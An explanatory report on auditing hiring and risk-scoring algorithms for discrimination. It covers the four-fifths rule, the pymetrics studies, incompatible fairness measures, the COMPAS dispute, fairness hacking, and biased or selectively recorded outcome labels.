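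Next, a data scientist runs the model on a separate reference group, typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their sex and race, with equal proportions from each protected group. The lowest group's pass rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest group's, both when the top half of scorers pass and when only the top 30% do. If a model fails, the software searches for another combination of game features that predicts well with a smaller gap. If it finds none, pymetrics may ask the employer to reconsider which employees the model should imitate. Pymetrics doesn't deploy a model until it passes.

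Wilson and colleagues audited this process in the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded the work, and four of its staff were among the paper's eight authors, but the auditors took some steps to protect their independence. Pymetrics paid the money as a grant to Northeastern University before seeing any findings. The auditors published the contract and the budget, and they kept their test methods secret from the company.

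The auditors examined the source code and seven completed model-building files, one with its data, to answer five questions. They found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly and that the models did not take race or sex as inputs. They tried to get a biased model past the check by manipulating the employee data, but failed. The software allowed a careless data scientist to upload an unchecked model, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made this unlikely. Some groups had more missing game data than others, but the method used to fill the gaps hardly changed the ratios. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to the limits they listed.

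The auditors had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict performance at work, which they felt unqualified to judge as computer scientists. They also could not establish whether the reference group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. They pointed to the company's annual checks of deployed models against real applicants as the safeguard if it did not, but they did not audit those checks.

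The audit was good evidence for a narrow claim, that pymetrics' standard process produced models that met the four-fifths rule on a reference group before release. Its scope limited what it could show more than its funding did. Raghavan and Kim argue that a model can pass such a test only on a particular dataset, not in general. A model that selects groups at equal rates in New York City may not do so in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later.

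### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues examined what the deployed models did with 4.2 million applications, which 3.4 million people submitted to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. They treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, following pymetrics' own practice in published analyses, and counted adverse impact only where the impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96.

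With all positions pooled, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No group's ratio fell below four-fifths. The results were different when the researchers separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications sent to these positions |
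|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The correction is needed because hundreds of tests will produce some significant gaps by luck. At the 5% level, 772 comparisons between groups with equal chances would produce about 39. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. It ranks the m tests from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if chance were the only cause. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / m, and flags the first k results as significant. In a batch of 100 tests, for example, it can flag exactly ten only if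 the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.005 or less.

The correction removed nearly all the findings for Hispanic applicants but well under half of those for Black and Asian applicants. The corrected figures are better for judging the vendor as a whole, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator may choose to investigate only the employers whose positions show adverse impact.

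In the study, 26% of Black applicants' applications, or about 40,000, went to positions with adverse impact against them. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of those applications would have succeeded, which is 7.5% of all applications from Black applicants. The 26% figure is the study's most quoted, but it is not the share of Black applicants whom the algorithm wrongly rejected. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications, or 3.8%. Adverse impact affected a much larger share of applications than of positions, probably in part because a gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants.

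Even moderate pooling concealed the pattern. When the researchers grouped positions by broad occupation, the average impact ratios for Black and Asian applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

Two differences may explain why models that had passed the company's check produced these results. The people who applied for a particular job may have differed from the reference group, and pymetrics set its cut-offs by percentile while the researchers used a fixed score. The study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. It also has no measure of how well applicants would have done the work, so it can't show whether a disparity was justified, which is a later step in a legal case. Race was missing for most applicants, and the researchers didn't see whom the employers hired. The findings concern one vendor's games, and results may differ for software that reads résumés.

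*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. Pymetrics' summary for applicants, *Understanding Your Assessment*, describes a yearly audit by the firm BABL AI under New York City's law and states, "This ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant." However, the law sets no passing mark, and Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately.

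Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the results surprised her because the published audits had led her to expect an example of best practice. She suspects that buyers take such audits at face value. According to HR Dive, she advises employers to find out who the algorithm screens out for each position, ideally by letting a random subset of applicants through and seeing how they fare.

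### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also examined the harm of a vendor rejecting the same individuals everywhere they apply. No impact ratio can detect this, because the vendor could still select every group at the same rate in every position. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so a person who applied to two companies could receive the same score from both.

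Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the four decisions were unrelated, about 3% of applicants would be rejected every time at the average rejection rate of 41.8% (0.418⁴). The researchers made a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than chance would produce for every number of applications. Among people with ten applications, 4% were rejected every time, although only 522 people applied that often and 84% of applicants applied just once.

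When the researchers had pymetrics run past applicants through 495 of its models, each of the 939 people with usable results got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

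For contrast, they reanalysed an experiment in which economists had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and found that repeated rejection was close to what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is limited because the economists had designed their applicants to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and separate human recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Some of the excess repeated rejection at pymetrics may therefore reflect real differences between applicants, but the researchers couldn't say how much without data on applicants' quality.

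### Small and intersecting groups

Testing each position separately makes the groups smaller. They become smaller still if the auditor looks at combinations such as Black women, who may face a disadvantage that neither Black men nor White women share. In the pymetrics data, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 26% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of that difference may come from the method, which compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate. The more small groups there are, the more likely it is that one of them has an unusually high rate by chance.

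The z-test itself becomes unreliable when counts are low, because it relies on an approximation that holds only for large samples. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose switching methods according to the size of the group. They compare each group with everyone outside it, which gives four counts: selected and rejected, inside and outside the group. If all four are at least 30, they use a close relative of the z-test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which works as follows:

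1. Treat every possible pair of selection rates as equally plausible before seeing the data.
2. Update those plausibilities with the four counts.
3. Draw thousands of pairs of rates from the result and calculate the gap for each pair.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps, and report a disparity only if the range excludes zero.

If 7 of 20 people are selected from one group and 10 of 20 from another, the range for the difference in selection rates is from about 41 percentage points against the first group to 15 points in its favour. An auditor who publishes that range gives readers far more information than one who publishes a ratio of 0.70.

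Ferrara and colleagues trained models on records of criminal defendants and on census data, using 20 random divisions of each dataset. A fixed limit of ten percentage points flagged one small group of defendants in roughly half of the divisions, depending on who fell into the test data. With their own test, they found insufficient evidence every time. In a large census group, the gap was under the limit but statistically significant.

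Better statistical methods can't make up for a group that is too small. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a result must be for a test at the 5% level to detect a disadvantage. If a system rejects half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage to a group of ten only when at least nine of them are rejected. If it rejects 90%, even the rejection of an entire group is significant only when the group has at least 35 members. With a 90% chance of rejection each, 35 people would all be rejected about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵), which is just rare enough to pass the test's threshold. An employer that rejects 90% of applicants and has 20 Black women among them could therefore reject all 20 without producing a significant result.

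A non-significant result in a small group therefore means that the auditor doesn't know whether there is adverse impact, and the auditor should write that in the report instead of "no adverse impact found". Including a longer period or several similar positions would add more people but also bring back the risks of pooling, so the auditor should show the separate figures as well.

### What the four-fifths rule can measure

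Federal agencies first used the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to examine, and American courts have generally declined to treat it as the test of disparate impact. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise popular fairness toolkits for building in the rule without its legal nuances. Some descriptions of the rule also get the arithmetic wrong. Ferrara and colleagues, for example, cite it as a 0.2 limit on the difference between two selection rates. Rates of 30% and 20% would pass that test, but their ratio is 0.67, below the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires.

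Because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, it can fail an employer with a small gap in selection rates and pass one with a much larger gap. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first fails with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only half a percentage point. The second passes with 0.81, although it turns away 27% of Black applicants and only 10% of White ones. The z-test also depends on how selective the employer is, because the variance p(1 − p) is largest when the selection rate p is one half. A five-point gap is easier to detect between 0.1% and 5.1% than between 50% and 55%.

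Developers who know the test can pass it without making the deployed system any fairer. A vendor that fears a low ratio can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, or use a dataset so small that no gap is statistically significant. It can also choose a cut-off at which the groups pass at equal rates even though the ranking still favours one of them, which matters if recruiters read from the top. Raghavan and Kim conclude that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later legal challenge.

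They nevertheless want audits to keep comparing selection rates, because the calculation uses only the system's decisions and people's group membership, not the labels. A model trained on prejudiced recruiters' decisions can look accurate against those records, but the gap in selection rates will still be visible. The comparison also gives firms a reason to look for models with smaller disparities, since models that are about equally accurate can differ widely in their disparities.

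Comparing selection rates ignores the labels, so a program could pass by picking applicants at random. Such a program would tend to select every group at the same rate, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to every qualified person it turned down.

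## Choosing a measure of error

An auditor can compare a program's decisions with applicants' outcomes to detect whether it picks applicants at random. The same comparison shows whether mistakes affect one group more than another, provided the recorded outcomes are correct, which is often doubtful. Even with perfect records, auditors can compare mistakes in several ways, and the same system can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

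### Four measures and the complaints behind them

In the hiring example, an applicant counts as suitable if the recorded outcome is positive. A group's prevalence, or base rate, is the share of its applicants who are suitable. It was 50% for men and 40% for women.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Men | Women | Complaint if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Share of all applicants the system advances | 50% | 40% | Women get fewer interviews |
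| Equal error rates | False positive rate | 20% | 20% | Unsuitable applicants have a better chance in one group |
| | False negative rate | 20% | 30% | The system turns away more of the suitable women |
| Equal predictive value | Share of those advanced who are suitable | 80% | 70% | A recommendation means less for a woman |
| Calibration | Share who are suitable among people with the same score | Needs scores | Needs scores | A score of 0.7 means one thing for men and another for women |

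Suitable applicants care most about false negatives, but a recruiter who sees only the applicants the screener advanced will care more about predictive value. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

A system can be calibrated without having equal predictive value across groups, and vice versa. Suppose a screener advances 50 men and 50 women. Forty of the men scored 0.9 and ten scored 0.6, while ten of the women scored 0.9 and 40 scored 0.6. If 90% of people who scored 0.9 and 60% of those who scored 0.6 are suitable in both groups, the scores are calibrated. But the predictive value is 84% for men (42 of 50 are suitable) and only 66% for women (33 of 50), because more of the women scored just above the threshold.

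### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that prevalence, predictive value and the two error rates are tied together by arithmetic. Take a group of n people with prevalence p, and write PPV for predictive value, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. The group has p × n suitable people, and the system finds all but the false negatives:

true positives = p × n × (1 − FNR)

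Predictive value is the share of true positives among everyone the system advances, so for each true positive there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives:

false positives = p × n × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing by the number of unsuitable people, (1 − p) × n, gives the identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose predictive value is 0.8 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in both groups, while prevalence is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B:

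group A: FPR = (0.5 / 0.5) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.7 = 0.175

group B: FPR = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.7 ≈ 0.044

An unsuitable person from group A is four times as likely to advance as one from group B. The calculation involves no prejudice, and retraining the model can't remove the constraint.

Unless the organisation changes the decision itself, as some critics recommend, it has to let one of the three quantities differ between the groups. It could accept the unequal false positive rates. It could lower group A's rate to group B's while keeping predictive value at 0.8, but then it would have to reject 82.5% of group A's suitable applicants. Or it could equalise both error rates at group A's level, but then only half of the people it advanced from group B would be suitable. Chouldechova thinks unequal predictive value may be the best choice in some cases. One way to produce it is to set a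 different threshold for each group, which in hiring would mean treating applicants differently because of their group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about three conditions on scores. The first is calibration in a strict sense. For example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 in each group must have a positive outcome. The second is that people with a positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people with a negative outcome. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence.

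A short argument shows why. Let a be the average score of suitable people and b the average score of unsuitable people, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its prevalence, so for each group

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

(p₁ − p₂) × (1 − a + b) = 0

If prevalence differs, a must equal 1 + b. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a is 1 and b is 0, which means the system never makes a mistake. The theorem holds for any way of producing scores, including human judgment.

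Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates in a similar way. A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the prevalence of suitable people in the group. If error rates match but prevalence differs, selection rates can match only if suitable and unsuitable people are equally likely to advance, which would make the screener no better than random selection. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026), researchers on educational and employment tests found such conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s.

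### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them were charged with a new crime within two years. It counted scores of 5 to 10 as high risk. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

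| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on error rates. Among defendants with no new offence on record, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as White ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the score had equal predictive value for both groups, and other researchers found it well calibrated. A high score therefore indicated about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

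Both sides' figures were correct, and the identity explains how that was possible. With prevalence at 51% among Black defendants and 39% among White defendants, a score with equal predictive value must have unequal error rates. Chouldechova calculated that if the score had the same predictive value and false positive rate for Black defendants as for White defendants, the false negative rate for Black defendants would rise to about 70%. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set its threshold too low, but she found a large imbalance at a higher threshold too. Differences in criminal history don't fully explain the imbalance. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

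The measures also differ in how sensitive they are to bad data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changed the predictive values but barely affected the error rates, because each error rate covers only people with the same outcome. Including too many reoffenders therefore has little effect on the false positive rate, but it makes a high-risk rating look more reliable than it is.

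### Choosing the result that looks best

An organisation whose system fails one measure can often find another that it passes. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a significant result. They do not accuse either side in the COMPAS dispute of deliberately choosing a measure to suit its case. They trained a model on an American survey of medical spending to predict how much care people would use, then compared Black and White people on 12 measures. Eight pointed to bias against Black people and four to bias against White people. These counts ignore the size of each gap, but a company could still quote whichever measure suited it.

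A company could use even a sound statistical correction to make a gap look like chance, by testing dozens of irrelevant characteristics and then correcting for all of them. Meding and Hagendorff found a 12-point racial gap in true positive rates, with a 95% interval that just excluded zero. When they adjusted the interval as if they had tested all 134 characteristics in the survey, it widened to include zero.

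Even with a fixed measure, a model's score can vary widely depending on how it is evaluated. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, built models to predict whether people on low incomes had public health insurance, and scored each by the largest gap between racial groups in true or false positive rates. Scores range from 0, meaning no gap, to 1. They evaluated every model in 28 ways, for example by merging all minorities into one group, leaving out small groups or testing only on people in Los Angeles. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9. One typical model scored 0.64 on the full test data with all groups separate, and 0 under another evaluation.

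The range is so wide partly because some groups were tiny, with the smallest making up about 0.01% of the data. The statistical justification for leaving such groups out is also a convenient excuse for doing so.

Developers can also influence the fairness score through design decisions they make before the evaluation begins. Simson and colleagues combined nine ordinary decisions, such as the type of model, the treatment of age and the threshold, in 61,440 ways. The resulting fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were only weakly related to accuracy. A responsible developer can use this freedom to look for a fairer model, but another developer can use it to pick one that happens to look fair on the test data.

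### How close a system can come to meeting them all

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few auditors demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values each to differ by up to five percentage points. They found that many combinations of these rates and values satisfy the identity as long as prevalence differs by less than 20 points.

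For example, the hiring screener advanced 28 suitable women and 12 unsuitable ones. If it had advanced 31 and 10 instead, the false negative rate for women would be 22.5%, the false positive rate 16.7% and the predictive value 75.6%. Each would be within five percentage points of the men's figure, and the impact ratio would be 0.82.

Matsui Smola and Smola calculated the minimum price of such a compromise. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two error-rate gaps must be at least

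|p₁ − p₂| × (1 − FNR − FPR)

where the error rates are those of either group. With the men's figures this comes to 0.10 × 0.60, or six percentage points. For groups A and B it is about 16 points. The conflict is therefore mild when prevalence is similar and serious when it is not.

A tolerance in percentage points can also be too loose. Suppose the system rejected 90% of suitable people in both A and B and kept predictive value at 0.8. The false positive rates would then be 2.5% and 0.6%. All three gaps would be under five points, even though the system would miss most suitable people and an unsuitable person from A would be four times as likely to advance as one from B.

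Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for lists that met all three tolerances and on which 70% of people had the predicted outcome. They found suitable lists of every size in American employment records, whether they compared sexes or races. They found none for results on a Ukrainian-language exam because prevalence was low, at 4% for female students and 11% for male students, even though the difference was only about six points. In diabetes data, where prevalence differed by 45 points, only lists of 5% to 10% of the patients met the criteria.

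These searches used the true outcomes to compile the lists. They show that a fair selection exists, but a model has only the inputs to work from and may not be able to find it. An auditor should ask how far apart the groups' prevalences are when told that the measures are incompatible, and should ask to see a working model that meets the measures when told that they are compatible.

### Fixing the measure before seeing the results

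Meding and Hagendorff's main remedy is for auditors to register their methods in advance, as researchers in medicine and psychology do before collecting data. An auditor would name and justify the groups and the measure, then report the result with its uncertainty, whatever it turned out to be. The plan should also fix the threshold and the people to include, since Simson and colleagues showed how much those choices matter.

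Registration works only if nobody has already seen the results. A vendor that has tested its model privately can register a measure it knows the model will pass, so the auditor should choose the measure, preferably before the vendor supplies any results. Choosing a measure also requires some knowledge of the data. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the right measure depends on which biases the data contain, and finding those biases requires a measure.

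Simson and colleagues prefer to publish the results of every plausible evaluation, so that readers can see whether a good score depends on one convenient choice. Meding and Hagendorff are wary of reporting every measure, because the measures reflect different ideas of fairness and will contradict one another. Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite list of tests, however long, and still fail another. The test it fails may not matter to anyone, so the theorem is a better argument against certifying systems as fair than against testing them.

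The two proposals are compatible if the auditor names one main measure beforehand and also publishes the counts of true and false positives and negatives for each group. Readers can calculate every measure in the hiring table except calibration from those counts; calibration requires the scores. ProPublica, Northpointe's critic, released both its counts and the data it had collected, and Chouldechova used that data to confirm Northpointe's claim of equal predictive value.

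## Checking whether the recorded outcomes are themselves biased

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which errors to count, but both relied on official records to decide who had reoffended. Such records leave out crimes that the police never detected. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) points out that popular measures, such as calibration and equal false positive rates, are calculated as if the recorded labels were correct. Researchers often acknowledge that labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

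If the labels carry past discrimination, an error measure rewards a model for repeating it. In the hiring example, the recruiters passed over ten women whom they would have called if they had been men, and the screener advanced only two of the ten. Moving these women to the correct cells changes the results:

| | Women, recruiters' record | Women, corrected record | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 40 | 50 | 50 |
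| False positive rate | 20% (12 of 60) | 20% (10 of 50) | 20% |
| False negative rate | 30% (12 of 40) | 40% (20 of 50) | 20% |
| Predictive value | 70% (28 of 40) | 75% (30 of 40) | 80% |

An auditor who compared false positive rates would find men and women equal on either record. But on the corrected record, the false negative rate for women is twice that for men, and only half of that gap appears in the recruiters' record. Prevalence is also equal after the correction, at 50%, so the company can't attribute the gap to the conflict between measures, which arises only when prevalence differs.

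Measured against the corrected record, a model that copied the recruiters exactly would reject ten of the 50 suitable women and none of the suitable men.

### Correcting forty labels

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the correction triples a visible gap. A screener assesses younger and older applicants. According to the record, 100 people in each group did not merit a callback, and the screener wrongly advanced 30 of the younger group and 20 of the older. The false positive rates are 0.30 and 0.20, a gap of 0.10.

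Now suppose that 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and that the screener advanced 15 of them. They belong with the people who did not merit a callback:

younger: (30 + 15) / (100 + 20) = 45 / 120 = 0.375

Suppose also that 20 older applicants missed out because of their age, and that the screener advanced 15 of these too. The record counted those 15 as mistakes, but they were correct decisions:

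older: (20 − 15) / (100 − 20) = 5 / 80 = 0.0625

The gap is now 0.3125. Much of the increase comes from the 15 older applicants whom the screener advanced against the recruiters' judgment. If the screener had rejected all 20, as a close copy of the recruiters would, the older group's rate would be 20 / 80 = 0.25, and the gap would be 0.125. The harm to older applicants would then appear in the false negative rate, so an auditor who suspects biased labels should check both kinds of error.

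### A test with 40,000 résumés

To measure label bias, an auditor needs to know what the decisions would have been without discrimination. Social scientists approximate this with audit studies, in which they send fictitious applications to real employers and randomly vary the characteristic of interest. Sariola and colleagues used a 2019 study of age discrimination by Neumark, Burn and Button, who had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 openings in 11 American cities, for jobs in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. Applicants for the same job had comparable skills and experience but were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The callback rate was 18% lower for the middle group than for the youngest, and 35% lower for the oldest than for the youngest.

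Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups, which gave callback rates of 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones. They then trained models to predict callbacks, as a company might to automate its recruiters' work. The inputs included the applicant's age group. Each model advanced the top-scoring 16% of applicants, to match the overall callback rate.

The researchers also tried a common remedy, rebalancing the training data. They randomly deleted older applicants who had received no callback until both groups had the same callback rate. The table gives the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. The model is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A positive number means the model favours younger applicants.

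| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.038 |
| Rebalanced | Original | −0.031 |
| Rebalanced | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 0.017 |

The rebalanced model seemed to favour older applicants slightly when tested on the original labels. On repaired labels, it favoured younger applicants about as much as the untreated model had seemed to. A neural network trained on the same rebalanced data had a gap of 0.095 on repaired labels. Rebalancing had equalised the callback rates, but the remaining records still included younger applicants whom employers had called because of their age, and the models learned from those records.

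The repair works as follows:

1. A random forest estimates each applicant's chance of a callback twice, once as a younger person and once as an older one. The difference is the estimated effect of age.
2. The procedure withdraws a callback from the younger applicant with the largest estimated effect, and gives one to an older applicant who had none.
3. It repeats the exchange until the callback rates are equal.

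With the study's counts, this takes about 400 changes in each direction, or 2% of the labels. The most useful finding for an auditor is that so few changes can reverse the apparent direction of the bias. The exact size of the gap is less certain. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that the repair may introduce new biases, depending on which labels it changes. They also used a random forest to choose the labels on which they then tested another random forest. The published pseudocode picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although by the study's reasoning it should pick those with the largest, so anyone who reuses the method should check the code. The models also predicted callbacks poorly. The random forest ranked an applicant with a callback above one without only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

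The repair assumes that callback rates would be equal if nobody discriminated. Randomisation justifies this assumption for fictitious résumés, but it has no such basis in an employer's own records, where the younger applicants may be better or worse qualified on average. If they are, changing labels until the rates match would replace one error with another.

The researchers' test of selection bias has this problem. They dropped résumés from the data until 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones listed Spanish, a skill that attracted callbacks. The rebalanced neural network then had a gap of −0.11 on the unrepaired labels and 0.27 on the repaired ones. An auditor who trusted the unrepaired labels would have reported bias against the young. But the repair equalised callback rates even though more of the younger applicants in this sample had a skill that employers may legitimately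 want, so 0.27 probably overstates the discrimination.

### Choosing the wrong outcome to predict

A label can be biased even if nobody made a prejudiced decision about the people in the data. The standard example is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

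The program was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its developer had trained it to predict their medical costs. Race was not an input. The scores were well calibrated for costs. At the median score, Black patients' medical costs in the following year were $5,147 and White patients' were $4,995. But the scores were badly biased as a measure of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, and laboratory results showed that Black patients' diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia were more severe.

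Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including practical barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Since less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, an accurate prediction of cost was bound to underestimate Black patients' needs.

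To estimate the effect on patients, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This widely quoted figure describes a selection made with knowledge of everyone's actual health, which no model has. The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and the differences were smaller:

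| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs that this 3% generated |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made cost predictions somewhat less accurate. Doctors' judgment made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

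According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Predicting cost was an understandable choice, because one aim of the extra care was to save money and most similar programs also predicted cost. An auditor with only the cost data would have found nothing wrong. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias because they had data on a second outcome that was closer to the program's purpose.

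### Outcomes recorded only for the people selected

Recorded outcomes can mislead even when every label is correct. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) uses this example to show that a guarantee of fairness among approved borrowers may not extend to all applicants, especially if earlier approvals were biased.

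Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, applied for loans, and 600 in each group would have repaid. The bank's loan officers were stricter with group B. The bank then tests a new model. Among applicants who would have repaid, the model approves 80% of those the officers approved and 40% of those they turned away, in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers the officers approved | 400 | 190 |
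| Of these, approved by the model | 320 | 152 |
| False negative rate the bank can measure | 20% | 20% |
| Good borrowers the officers turned away | 200 | 410 |
| Of these, approved by the model | 80 | 164 |
| False negative rate among all good borrowers | 33% | 47% |

The bank would report equal error rates because most of the good borrowers from group B are missing from its test. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and financial auditing. In some of these fields, the missing outcome exists but nobody has recorded it, as when a patient has a disease but doctors did not test for it. In others, the outcome never occurred. For example, a person who got no loan had nothing to repay, which *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) treats as a separate case. Obtaining missing outcomes can also be unethical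 if it requires releasing potential criminals or leaving sick patients untreated, two examples mentioned in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

Lenders have long used "reject inference" to estimate whether rejected applicants would have repaid, based on the outcomes of approved borrowers. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions, including methods that give more weight to borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants. These estimates are less reliable when the two groups differ in ways the file doesn't record. If loan officers relied on an applicant's manner at interview, for example, two people with identical files may have quite different chances of repaying.

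Courts offer a better solution where they assign cases to judges roughly at random. The judges then see similar defendants, but some release many more than others. Researchers can compare outcomes from the strictest judge to the most lenient and extrapolate to what would happen if a judge released everyone. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied this approach to bail decisions in New York City and found that both a sophisticated model and a simple regression discriminated against Black defendants, although neither had race in its training data. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) then used the method to build models that removed this discrimination and predicted misconduct more accurately. A bank could do the same if it assigned applications to loan officers at random, but the estimates would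 be unreliable if even the most lenient officer rejected most applicants.

### Which flaws in the data do the most harm

Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues suggest that biased labels deserve more of an auditor's limited time than under-representation, the flaw that discussions of fairness often begin with. They altered the training data in seven datasets and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. They simulated under-representation by deleting some or all of the disadvantaged group, and label bias by changing some of that group's positive labels to negative. They then measured the gap between groups in true positive rate, the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model marks as positive.

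They also trained a second model to guess group membership from the other inputs, to measure how strongly those inputs acted as proxies for it. The final column below gives this model's score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Dataset and groups compared | No added flaw | Group deleted entirely | A fifth of positives changed | All positives changed | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
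| Income, by sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
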